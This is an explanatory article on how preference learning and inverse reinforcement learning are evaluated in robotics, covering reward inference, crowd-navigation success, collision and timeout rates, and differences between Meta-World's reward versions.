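# Evaluating preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning on robot navigation and manipulation tasks

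## What does a preference-learning method learn, and how is it tested?

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot receives a number, called the reward, after each step, and training searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Someone has to write the rule that produces these rewards, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write it well. For example, it is easy to write a rule for reaching the far end of a hall, but hard to write one for getting there without making people uncomfortable. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and preference learning instead infer the rule from what people provide. IRL uses demonstrations of good behaviour, and preference learning uses judgments of which of two behaviours is better. Researchers mostly judge the inferred rule indirectly, by training a robot on it and counting how often the robot succeeds.

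### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot has to cross a ten-metre corridor while a person walks through the middle of it. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. One policy drives straight ahead at one metre per step and is within half a metre of the person for two steps. Another stops six metres short of the goal, waits three steps for the person to pass, and then continues.

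The reward function gives a number to each step. In this example, it subtracts 0.1 for every metre between the robot and the goal, and a further *b* if the step ends within half a metre of a person. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one attempt at the task. The penalties for driving straight on total 4.5 for distance and 2*b* for closeness, while waiting has a distance penalty of 6.3 and no closeness penalty. The straight policy therefore has the better return when *b* is below 0.9 (−5.5 against −6.3 at *b* = 0.5), and the waiting policy does when *b* is above 0.9 (−6.3 against −8.5 at *b* = 2). Regret is the true return lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. If *b* is really 2 and waiting is the best the robot can do, the straight policy has a regret of 2.2.

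Most papers also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, with γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward fourteen steps away counts for about half its original value. Because people walk differently in each episode, training aims to raise the average return over many episodes.

Hand-written rewards in real navigation research look much like this one. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) quotes a typical example from earlier work: +1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, a small penalty that grows as the robot comes too close to someone, and zero otherwise. Wang and colleagues object that distance is only part of what makes people comfortable near a robot, and that a robot can score well on such a rule by behaving oddly, for instance by repeatedly turning 180 degrees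 to avoid a collision.

### Learning the reward from demonstrations

In the corridor, IRL would infer *b* from recordings of a person steering the robot across. The classic version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable quantities such as the distance to the goal or the number of steps spent near a person. The learner adds up the features along the demonstrated paths and looks for weights under which its own behaviour has the same average totals. The true return is a weighted sum of those totals, so if the learner finds such weights, the robot earns the same true return as the demonstrator, even though nobody knows the true weights. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out this argument, which holds only if the features include everything the demonstrator cared about.

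Matching the totals does not settle the weights, since many reward functions explain the same behaviour: a person who always waits could have a *b* of 1 or of 50. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way of choosing that is still the textbook one, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) derives it in much the same form. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated totals, take the one with maximum entropy, that is, the one that commits itself to nothing further. It has the form

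P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

where R(path) is the return under the current weights and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra point of return multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. The demonstrator may therefore make mistakes, but expensive mistakes should be rare. If the two corridor paths were the only ones and *b* were 2, a demonstrator would wait on 90% of crossings. Read backwards, a demonstrator who waits nine times in ten puts *b* at about 2, provided that people's lapses really follow the formula.

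To fit the weights, the learner repeatedly compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with the totals that its current weights predict, and moves the weights by a fraction of the difference. For example, if people spend 0.2 steps per crossing close to somebody and the model predicts 1.5, the penalty for being close to people goes up.

Ziebart's group learned a reward from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as road type, speed and kind of turn. On withheld trips, the most likely route under the learned reward shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The test measured how well the reward predicts the routes people take, and it did not require a robot to drive.

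Summing over all paths is feasible on a road map but not for a robot arm, because its motion is continuous. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) avoids the sum by using a classifier. The method trains the classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of the current policy, turns its output into a reward, improves the policy on that reward, and repeats the process.

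### Learning the reward from comparisons

Good demonstrations are hard to get because people struggle to steer a robot with many joints, and what they do at the controls may not be what they want the robot to do. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. Asking people to choose between two recordings avoids both problems, but each answer carries at most one bit of information, far less than a full demonstration, so a method needs many answers.

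Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this practical for neural networks. They showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. The person picked one clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them, in which case the pair dropped out of the data. An answer took three to five seconds on average. To turn the answers into a reward function, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

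P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the returns of the two clips under the learned reward. If they are 3 and 2, then exp(3) is about 20.1, exp(2) is about 7.4, and the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 20.1 / 27.5, or about 0.73. (This is the maximum-entropy formula again, with only two paths to choose from.) The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chose A, and about 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the reward function to reduce the total loss over all comparisons.

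To account for human error, Christiano's team assumed that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95, even when one option is much better than the other.

Only the difference between the returns enters the formula, so clips worth 103 and 102 also give 0.73. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, point out that adding a constant to every reward therefore changes no preference. Multiplying the rewards does change the predictions. With returns of 30 and 20, the 0.73 becomes practically 1. The spread of a learned reward thus reflects how consistently the teacher chose, and its zero point has no meaning. An average learned reward of 40 for one method and 25 for another is therefore no evidence that the first is better.

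### Online, offline, and without an explicit reward

Preference-learning methods differ in when they collect comparisons. In online preference learning, the robot practises with the current reward, people compare clips of its latest behaviour, the method updates the reward from their answers, and the cycle repeats. Christiano's group ran their system this way and also tested asking all the questions at the start, which worked poorly. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, and the reward was unreliable there. In Pong, one agent trained only on early comparisons learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies.

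Online learning needs people on call throughout training, and a robot that practises among pedestrians can hurt someone. Offline methods instead learn from a fixed set of recordings. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 500,000 recorded steps of a simulated robot in a crowd. The robot reached its goal in 76.2% of episodes and collided in 23.6%. Instead of human teachers, a program compares pairs of clips from these recordings. It ranks a clip without a collision above a clip with one. If both or neither contain a collision, it ranks the clip with more progress towards the goal higher. A reward function fitted to these comparisons then scores each recorded step, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to train a policy without any new driving.

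The program splits each label between the two clips, 0.9 to 0.1 when a collision decides the preference and roughly 0.7 to 0.3 when progress does, with a small adjustment for time spent dangerously close to pedestrians. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a single pair with a 0.9 label fits best when the clip returns differ by about 2.2, and a pair with a 0.7 label when they differ by about 0.85. The choice of label values therefore determines, to a fair extent, how heavily the learned reward penalizes collisions.

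Hejna and Sadigh drop the separate reward function. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a Q-function, which estimates the return if the robot takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Subtracting the discounted value of the next situation from that estimate gives an implied reward for the present step. They put this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the Q-function to the comparisons directly. *SP3O* (2026) also learns from comparisons of clips without a reward model. For methods like these, the behaviour of the finished policy is the obvious thing to measure, and comparisons between papers rely on it even more.

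### The usual test, stage by stage

A typical evaluation runs through six stages, and error can enter at every one.

1. People supply demonstrations or comparisons. Both can leave out what matters. Wang and colleagues warn that demonstrations without a single collision may produce a policy that values comfort and neglects safety. Comparisons carry the teachers' biases into the reward, as *PAWS* (2026), a preference-based method for simulated manipulation and locomotion, acknowledges.

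2. A program fits the reward. It may reproduce the answers it has seen and fail on others, above all in situations that no clip shows. Christiano and colleagues set aside about 37% of the comparisons for each of their reward networks to keep this in check.

3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the fitted reward. The training can fall short even when the reward is right, and it can find behaviour that the reward overrates. Hejna and Sadigh describe errors that pass from the reward to the critic, the network that estimates future return, and from there to the policy, so that results vary a good deal between runs.

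4. The robot attempts the task in test episodes, usually in simulation. Chen and colleagues use six pedestrians in a circle of four metres' radius, all of whom move by ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance rule. Real pedestrians are under no obligation to do the same.

5. The researchers count outcomes, in navigation mostly the shares of episodes that end in success, collision or timeout. Definitions vary. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) reports active and passive collisions with people as separate rates, where Chen's group reports a single one.

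6. They compare the counts with those of baselines, other methods under the same conditions. A gap can come from luck or from more careful tuning of the new method. Christiano's main baseline was reinforcement learning on the true reward, the one the benchmark's designers wrote. On the simulated robots, 700 human comparisons nearly matched it. With 1,400 computer-generated ones the learned reward did slightly better than the true one, perhaps because it gave credit earlier for behaviour that usually leads to success.

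The final number combines all of these factors. A robot that times out in the corridor may have learned a *b* so high that it never passes anyone, or it may have learned the right *b* and then trained badly.

### Preference accuracy and the hidden true reward

Preference accuracy is a common measure that evaluates only the second stage. It is the share of held-out comparisons (those not used in fitting) in which the learned reward ranks the two behaviours as the teacher did. If the reward agrees with the teacher on 164 of 200 such comparisons, the accuracy is 82%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

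Even the true reward may not reach 100% accuracy. If the teacher chooses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes and the true returns in every test pair differ by one point, the true reward agrees with the teacher only 73% of the time. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the learned reward is poor or that the test pairs are close, and accuracies from papers that use different clips are not comparable. Accuracy also treats a reward that slightly favors the right clip the same as one that strongly favors it, although policies trained on the two could behave quite differently.

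A benchmark needs to score the finished policy by a standard hidden from the learner, either a true reward or a plain success condition such as "the robot is at the goal". The learned reward is unsuitable because the policy was built to score highly on it, and would do so in the corridor even if *b* had the wrong sign. Fu and colleagues train an expert on the true reward, record its demonstrations, and hide the reward from the IRL algorithm. Christiano's team also removed a less obvious clue to the goal, which is that episodes in the standard versions of their robot tasks end when the robot falls over. They made the episodes equally long and put a penalty into the true reward instead.

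The training labels and the evaluation score are less separate when both come from the same list of criteria. Chen's program labels clips as preferred when the robot avoids collisions and makes progress towards the goal, and the evaluation then reports collision and success rates. Good rates show that the robot's behaviour reflects these two programmed criteria after reward fitting and policy training, but they are poor evidence that the method has captured the broader social norms it is meant to learn.

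Some tasks have no true reward to hide from the learner, and these are the tasks people want preference learning for. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. Nobody had written a reward for a backflip, so they could not report return or calculate regret, and they offered a video as evidence instead.

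## What do success, collision and timeout rates show in robot navigation?

Success, collision and timeout rates in papers on crowd navigation measure how a policy performs among one particular set of pedestrians, nearly always simulated. Policies that succeed 99% of the time can drop to 50% when the pedestrians stop making way for them, so readers need to know how the pedestrians behave to interpret the rates.

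### The standard simulation

Many of these papers use CrowdNav, a simulator from 2019 in which the robot and the pedestrians are discs on a flat floor. Its usual task is circle crossing, in which everyone starts on a circle and heads for the opposite side, so the paths meet near the middle. *Multi-target Robot Navigation in Crowds Based on History Interaction Information* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses a circle with a radius of four metres, shifts the starting points at random by up to half a metre, and caps the robot's speed at one metre per second. An unobstructed crossing is therefore about eight metres and takes about eight seconds.

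The pedestrians follow a rule called ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance). At every step, each pedestrian picks a collision-free velocity close to the one it prefers, assuming that the other party will do half of the avoiding. This works when everyone can see everyone else. Researchers can also make the robot invisible to the pedestrians, who then avoid one another but not the robot, so the robot has to do all of the avoiding itself.

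Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this choice in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, with 20 pedestrians in a 12-metre square. Policies trained with a visible robot, which pedestrians react to, succeeded in 99.07% of tests with a visible robot. In tests with an invisible robot, which pedestrians ignore, they succeeded in 50.48% of episodes and collided in the rest. Policies trained with an invisible robot succeeded in 96.93% of tests with an invisible robot and 99.92% with a visible one. Apparently the policies trained with a visible robot had learned to rely on people getting out of the way. Training with an invisible robot is common and looks like the safer choice, since some real pedestrians are looking at their phones. However, testing only with an invisible robot does not measure how well a robot cooperates with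 people who react to it.

### Three rates that add up to one

The success rate is the share of test episodes in which the robot reaches its goal within the time limit and without a collision. The collision rate is the share that end in a collision, and the timeout rate is the share that reach the time limit without any other ending. If every episode ends in exactly one of these ways, then

success rate + collision rate + timeout rate = 1

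A success rate of 90% means that 10% of runs failed, but those failures could all be collisions or all be timeouts. A reader needs at least two of the three rates to know which.

The three rates do not always add up to 100%. In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027) found that about 0.1% of their episodes met two ending conditions in the same step, so their rates add up to slightly more than 100%. The difference is larger when a collision does not end the episode. A robot can then bump into someone and still reach the goal, and a paper has to specify whether that counts as a success.

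Yu's group tested several methods 500 times each, with five pedestrians and an invisible robot. A robot that itself followed ORCA had success, collision and timeout rates of 43.4%, 56.6% and 0.0%. RGL, a 2020 method that represents the crowd as a network of interacting agents, had 93.0%, 4.0% and 3.0%. The group's own basic method, SACGNN, had 97.8%, 1.8% and 0.4%. Its full version, SH-SACGNN, also uses the recent movements of everyone in the crowd and picks the best of four candidate moves at each step. In episodes, the results look like this:

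| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Timed out | Average time of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 217 | 283 | 0 | 10.91 s |
| RGL | 465 | 20 | 15 | 9.98 s |
| SACGNN | 489 | 9 | 2 | 10.51 s |
| SH-SACGNN | 497 | 3 | 0 | 10.98 s |

ORCA did poorly because it has the robot do only half of the avoiding and leaves the rest to the pedestrians, who could not see the robot. The table is therefore weak evidence about how ORCA would do among people who cooperate. Few episodes separate the learned methods, with SACGNN having 11 fewer collisions and 13 fewer timeouts than RGL.

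### Why average times can mislead

RGL has the fastest average time in the table, but that average covers only its successful runs. Suppose nine crossings are easy and take 10 seconds each, while the tenth is hard and takes 20. A robot that crashes on the hard crossing averages 10 seconds, while one that completes all ten averages 11 and looks slower, even though it completed one more crossing.

Yu and colleagues give this as the reason their full method is a second slower than RGL. If SH-SACGNN had matched RGL's average on 465 of its successful crossings, the other 32 would have had to average about 25.5 seconds, more than three times as long as an unobstructed crossing. Some may have taken that long, but the robot was probably also slower on ordinary crossings.

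Path length has a similar problem, and papers differ on which episodes they include. Yao's group averages it over all episodes, including crashes, so a robot that crashes early gets a short path. In one of their tests, where pedestrians walk in tight groups, a robot steered by the social force model (an older rule that treats people as repelling one another) collided in 97.44% of episodes. It also had the shortest average path and time of any method in that test, but the time was averaged over only the 32 of 1,250 episodes (2.56%) that succeeded.

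One remedy is success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed episode scores zero, and a successful one scores the shortest possible distance divided by the distance driven. A robot that drives ten metres to a goal eight metres away scores 0.8. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) recommends SPL along with plain success, collisions and timeouts. SPL stops a robot from improving its score by failing the hard cases, but it also penalizes detours that give people space.

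### Timeouts and the freezing robot

Whether a run counts as a timeout depends on the time limit, which differs between studies. Yao's group allows 50 seconds, and Malmir's group allows 20 seconds for routes of about six metres. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at three times the time needed to go straight to the goal, which would be 24 seconds for Yu's eight-metre crossing. A robot that needed 22 seconds for that crossing would time out under Malmir's limit but succeed under the other two.

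Researchers read timeouts as a sign of the freezing robot problem. In a dense crowd, a planner that ignores how people make room for one another may classify every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops where a person would have walked through. If it stays stopped until the time limit, the episode counts as a timeout.

Timeouts and freezing are only loosely connected. Zhu's group also recorded the share of time steps in which the robot's speed fell to zero, and their results show that a robot can time out without freezing. In a simulated crowd whose pedestrians reacted to the robot, an older learned method called SARL timed out in 15% of episodes but stood still in only 0.3% of steps. It took long detours, with an average path of 42.6 metres compared with 30.9 for HiCrowd, the group's own method. When pedestrians in the same type of crowd did not react, a planner without any learned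 component stood still more often, in 2.3% of steps, but never timed out.

A robot that stops can also be hit before the time limit. Malmir and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes at each of three crowd sizes, and their robot timed out in fewer than 0.5% of episodes at every size. Collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% with five people to 17.4% with ten. With ten people, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of these collisions, and the robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second in 38%. They then added a rule that stopped the robot's forward motion whenever it was within two seconds of a possible collision. Timeouts rose from 0.4% to 14.0%, but collisions also rose, to 30.9%, because the simulated pedestrians walked into the stationary robot.

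Malmir's group think the reward they wrote probably explains both the few timeouts and the many collisions. It gives a bonus for forward motion and subtracts 50 points for either a timeout or a collision, so waiting is rarely worthwhile. They do not recommend the low timeout rate as a target, because among real people a short stop is a safer failure than a collision. A learned reward can also cause timeouts, as a very high *b* would in the corridor.

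### What recent methods achieve

HiCrowd has the robot join groups of pedestrians heading in the same direction. A learned policy picks a point to follow, and a planner steers the robot towards it. Zhu's group tested it on ETH-UCY, a collection of recordings of real pedestrians. In one test, the recorded pedestrians follow their original paths whatever the robot does. In the other, simulated pedestrians have the same starting points and goals, but ORCA controls them, so they react to the robot.

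In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead change how far ahead the robot plans, based on a prediction of which pedestrians will cooperate. They tested this method among 20 pedestrians and varied how many reacted to the robot.

| Paper | Pedestrians | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malmir and colleagues | 5, reacting only to a robot in front of them | 93.4% | 4.5% people, 1.9% walls | 0.3% |
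| Malmir and colleagues | 10, reacting in the same way | 78.8% | 17.4% people, 3.6% walls | 0.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Recorded, reacting | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Recorded, not reacting | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Shi and colleagues | 20, half reacting | 96.4% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | 20, none reacting | 87.6% | 11.6% | 0.8% |

Timeouts have nearly disappeared in these results, while collisions remain common when pedestrians are numerous or do not cooperate. The table does not rank the three methods. Malmir's group warn against ranking methods from their own comparison with earlier work, because the robots, walls, distances and pedestrian behaviour all differ. Several papers test ORCA as a method for steering the robot, so its results help in comparing their tests. Its success rate is 43.4% in Yu's tests and 67.84% in the main test by Yao's group. It ranges from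 66.4% to 84.8% in Shi's paper and from 61% to 97% in Zhu's. A new method with 90% success could therefore be much better than ORCA or worse, depending on the test.

Even within one test, the method with the higher success rate can collide more often, because the rate treats collisions and timeouts as equally bad. In Zhu's tests with pedestrians who did not react, HiCrowd succeeded in 88% of 500 episodes and the plain planner in 76%. But HiCrowd collided 60 times and never timed out, while the planner collided 45 times and timed out 75 times. Anyone who considers a collision more than five times as bad as a timeout should prefer the planner, since HiCrowd had 15 more collisions and 75 fewer timeouts.

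Shi's paper reports that its new method had half as many collisions as GST-RL, the best of the older methods it tested. This is true when half of the pedestrians react: the new method collided 7 times in 250 tests and GST-RL 14 times. When none react, the new method collided more often than GST-RL, 29 times compared with 25. It had a higher success rate in that setting only because it timed out 2 times, compared with 18 for GST-RL.

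### Measuring how close the robot comes

A robot can reach its goal without touching anyone and still make people uncomfortable, so many papers also measure how close it gets to them. Shi's group reports the share of time steps in which the robot is within a set safety distance of any pedestrian. With half of the pedestrians reacting, that share was 20.40% for their method and 11.51% for GST-RL. Their method had the higher success rate, but its robot spent nearly twice as much of its time too close to people. The researchers describe a low value as a sign of more natural social behaviour, so the higher share is a drawback of their method.

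Yao's intrusion time ratio has a similar name but measures the share of steps in which the robot enters space that a pedestrian is about to occupy. The method lets the designer limit intrusion. Under the strictest limit, the robot intruded in 2.73% of steps, took 18.52 seconds on average, and succeeded in 96.96% of tests. Under the loosest, it intruded in 7.31% of steps, took 12.97 seconds on average, and succeeded in 93.76%. The stricter limit improved both politeness and safety but made the robot take longer. Politeness and safety do not always improve together, since ORCA had the lowest intrusion ratio in the group's main comparison, 1.10%, but collided in 27.52% of episodes.

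Minimum distance is the closest the robot comes to anyone during an episode. Zhu's group compares the average minimum distance with a social distance of 1.2 metres, and HiCrowd's average is above that in every test. With pedestrians who do not react, the average is 1.55 metres, even though 12% of the episodes end in a collision. An average can stay high despite a few terrible crossings if most are comfortable. For this reason, Francis and colleagues recommend publishing histograms or other information about the spread, especially for safety.

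Their guidelines grew out of a 2022 symposium on social navigation. They define a socially navigating robot as one that achieves its own goals while adapting its behaviour to avoid worsening the experience of those around it. Success and collision rates cover only a small part of the eight principles they list, which include safety, comfort, politeness and making the robot's intentions easy to read. The guidelines recommend reporting many standard measures, along with settings such as the time limit and the distance that counts as too close. They treat simulation mainly as a way to weed out bad policies before a robot meets people. To find out how social a policy is, researchers need people's reactions, through surveys or measures built from human data.

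The guidelines also separate timeouts from failure to get closer to the goal for a given period and from the total time spent nearly motionless. Reporting all three would distinguish a robot taking detours, as SARL does, from one that has frozen.

Francis and colleagues also describe robots that had a good safety record around their developers and then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way. The same thing happened to Yao's policies in simulation. A collision rate measured with real people therefore depends on who those people are.

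### What papers on learned rewards measure instead

Most of the methods above use rewards that researchers wrote by hand. Researchers who learn the reward from people must choose whether to report the same rates. Chen's group, which used a program to compare recorded clips, reports them. Wang, Wang and Min tested their preference-trained robot in simulation, but they also had a physical robot navigate around ten participants because simulated pedestrians can't report how comfortable they feel.

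IRL studies based on recordings of pedestrians often test whether the learned reward reproduces human paths. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a maximum-entropy model like Ziebart's to the paths of people walking near one another. They compared it with other models of pedestrian behaviour and ran it on a robot in an office. Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian-Robot Coordination*, learned costs (rewards with the sign reversed) from public recordings of crowds. They tested whether minimizing these costs reproduced paths held back from training, then used the costs to steer a robotic wheelchair among pedestrians.

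Similarity to human paths is a more direct test of a learned reward than success is, because it measures how well the reward explains people's choices. Ziebart's comparison of predicted and actual taxi routes was a test of this kind. But similarity can be a misleading measure of navigation. Suppose a person passed someone on the left with a metre to spare, and the robot passes on the right with the same clearance. The two paths are about two metres apart there, although nobody is worse off. A path 20 centimetres from the human one scores much better, even though it might clip someone's shoulder. Kretzschmar's model addresses the first problem by assigning a probability to passing on each side.

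Using recordings also causes a problem, because when a robot replaces one recorded person, the others still move as they did in response to that person. If the robot takes a different path, it meets people who do not react to it, as in Zhu's harder test. People also may not want a robot to imitate them perfectly, if the preference for timid autonomous cars extends to robots in corridors.

Success and collision rates avoid these problems, since any path that reaches the goal without a collision counts. They show whether the learned reward and the training together produce a robot that can reach its goal safely. But a robot may not need a learned reward to do this. Yu and colleagues reached 99.4% success with a hand-written reward much like the one Wang's group criticized, plus a bonus for progress. If a robot trained on human preferences also reaches 99% in the same simulation, the result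 does not show that the preferences added anything.

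## How is success scored in robot manipulation?

Papers on robot arms usually report a single success rate, the share of test episodes in which the arm gets an object where it should be. A timeout counts as a failure, but collisions often don't affect the score. The rate depends on how close the object must be to its target and whether it has to stay there. In Meta-World, a popular set of simulated tasks, the rate also depends on which of two reward functions the researchers trained with, and published comparisons have mixed the two.

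### Success in Meta-World

Meta-World has 50 tabletop tasks for one simulated arm, such as opening a drawer, pushing a puck, or picking up an object and placing it at a target. Yu, Quillen and colleagues built it (*Meta-World*, 2019) to test robots that learn many tasks at once, but researchers also use single tasks from it to test preference learning. Objects and targets start in different positions in each episode.

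Each task has its own success condition, typically a distance. In *MemCorr-DP* (2026), for example, an arm has to open or close something by its handle. Opening succeeds when the handle is within 8 centimetres of its target along one axis, and closing succeeds when the straight-line distance is within 8 centimetres. The arm does not have to be holding the handle or keep it there. The episode ends at the first success or after 200 steps.

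The number of test episodes varies between papers. *MemCorr-DP* uses 50 object arrangements in its main test, each in both directions and with three training seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices), for 300 episodes per method. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 episodes per task for each of ten seeds, so its score for a set of ten tasks is based on 5,000 episodes but only ten separately trained policies.

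Papers also differ on when the condition has to hold. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the original protocol, which counts an episode as a success if the condition holds at any moment. *CoMPS* (2021) follows the same rule, but *Chunking the Critic* (2025) checks the condition only at the final step, on the grounds that this is closer to real use.

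Suppose an arm pushes a puck towards a target in 100 episodes. The puck stops on the target in 60 episodes, slides across it and stops beyond it in 25, and misses in 15. The success rate is 85% if the puck can be on the target at any moment in the episode, and 60% if it must be there at the end. A longer time limit raises the any-moment rate, because an arm that moves aimlessly has more chances to push the puck onto the target by accident.

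Someone who asks a robot to put a cup on a shelf wants the cup to be there afterwards, so the final-step rule seems better for most household tasks. But it can be too harsh, because a robot that places the cup well and then knocks it over while waiting for the episode to end would fail, even though its owner could have switched it off once it had finished.

### Two reward functions under one name

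The success condition determines the score, but most methods train on a reward that also gives credit for getting closer to success. Meta-World has had two sets of these rewards, which McLean's group calls V1 and V2. V2 replaced V1 in the software at some point without proper documentation, so two papers that use Meta-World may have trained on different rewards.

V1's reward functions come from a single one for picking up an object and placing it behind a wall, which was adapted to the other tasks by removing stages. The original function rewards the arm for following a fixed sequence: move above the object, go down, close the gripper, lift high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal, and lower the object. In the pick-and-place task, the reward for a single step starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 at success. V2 has 50 mostly separate functions that range from 0 to 10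 and are meant to prescribe as little as possible about how the arm should move.

McLean and colleagues retrained several algorithms on both versions. The table shows three of them, each of which learns ten tasks with a single policy. The published success rates come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

| Algorithm | Published | Retrained on V1 | Retrained on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% (V1) | 71.4% | 84.9% |
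| PaCo | 85.4% (V2) | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% (V2) | 61.4% | 83.2% |

When both train on the same reward, Soft Modularization outperforms MOORE by 10 percentage points on V1 and by less than 2 on V2. MOORE's published figure is 17 points higher than Soft Modularization's, but it came from V2 and Soft Modularization's came from V1. Most of that lead was apparently due to the easier V2 reward.

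All the multi-task algorithms the group tested did better on V2. The researchers attribute this to V2 rewards having a similar size in every task, which makes it easier for one Q-function to estimate returns for all of them. Some other algorithms, such as MAML, which learns to adapt quickly to new tasks, did about equally well on both versions. The ten-task results are more reliable than those for all 50 tasks, where the paper gives two different V2 scores for MOORE, 65.3% and 72.0%.

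The new release of Meta-World keeps both versions and lets researchers choose. One of the other variants comes from *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt the tasks in a faster simulator with a different arm and retuned the rewards, so its success rates are not results on either version.

### What the reward version does to preference labels

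Many preference-learning experiments replace people with a simulated teacher, a program that answers preference queries using the true reward. On Meta-World, the choice between the V1 and V2 rewards can therefore affect both the preference labels and the baseline trained on the true reward.

The two versions can rank the same clips differently. Suppose one clip shows the arm lifting an object high before moving it sideways, and another shows it carrying the object straight to the goal, with no wall in the way. A V1 teacher could prefer the high lift because lifting is one of V1's steps, while a V2 teacher could prefer the direct route. A reward fitted to the V1 labels would then encourage an unnecessary detour.

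The size of the rewards also matters if the teacher's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If the returns of two clips differ by 1% of the largest one-step reward, the difference is about 12 points in V1 and 0.1 in V2. The V1 teacher then picks the better clip almost every time, while the V2 teacher picks it 52.5% of the time. Researchers have to rescale the rewards to make the two teachers equally reliable.

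A more serious problem, reported by McLean's group, is that for some tasks, optimizing the V1 reward never produces a policy with a high success rate. A method that recovered V1 perfectly from preferences would do badly on those tasks, and might do worse than a method that got V1 slightly wrong.

V2 has the opposite problem because its designers adjusted it until PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Human judgments have not been tuned like this to lead a learner to the success condition, so a high success rate with V2 labels is weak evidence that a method would do as well with human labels.

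### Robomimic and real robots

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) transferred preference labels from one manipulation task to another and tested the result on Meta-World and Robomimic. Robomimic is a smaller benchmark whose recorded human demonstrations make it convenient for offline methods. Three of its tasks recur in the literature: Lift, where the arm raises a cube off the table; Can, where it moves a drinks can into a bin; and Square, where it fits a square nut over a peg. As in Meta-World, success depends on where the object is, not on how it got there.

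Experiments on real robots usually have only a handful of tasks, and the researchers write the success conditions themselves. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, use five:

- **Press:** push a toaster's handle all the way down without missing it or making invalid contact.
- **Insertion:** fit a block into the matching hole of a shape-sorting board.
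- **Pick:** lift a toy banana off a plate without disturbing the other objects "excessively".
- **Pick & Place:** put an eggplant on a plate so that it stays there after release.
- **Assembly:** move a part from one peg to another so that it remains in place.

These conditions are stricter than Meta-World's in some ways, since several require the object to stay put and two concern how the arm behaves. They are also vaguer, so two observers could disagree about whether the robot disturbed the other food excessively.

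PACT, the method in this paper, gets its preferences from a person who watches the robot train and takes over when it goes wrong. PACT treats each takeover as a comparison in which the person's action is better than the one the robot would have chosen. It lowers its value estimates for the moves that led to the takeover and shifts the policy towards the person's action. The main baseline, HIL-SERL, also learns from takeovers but does not use them as comparisons.

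Average success across the five tasks rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT. Assembly, where success rose from 10.0% to 62.5%, accounts for 43% of that gain. On the other four tasks, the average rose from 70.0% to 87.5%, which is still a clear improvement if it holds up in repeated training runs.

### Human intervention rate

PACT also needed less human help than HIL-SERL. The intervention rate, the share of steps in which a person controls the robot, was 32.3% with PACT and 47.1% with HIL-SERL.

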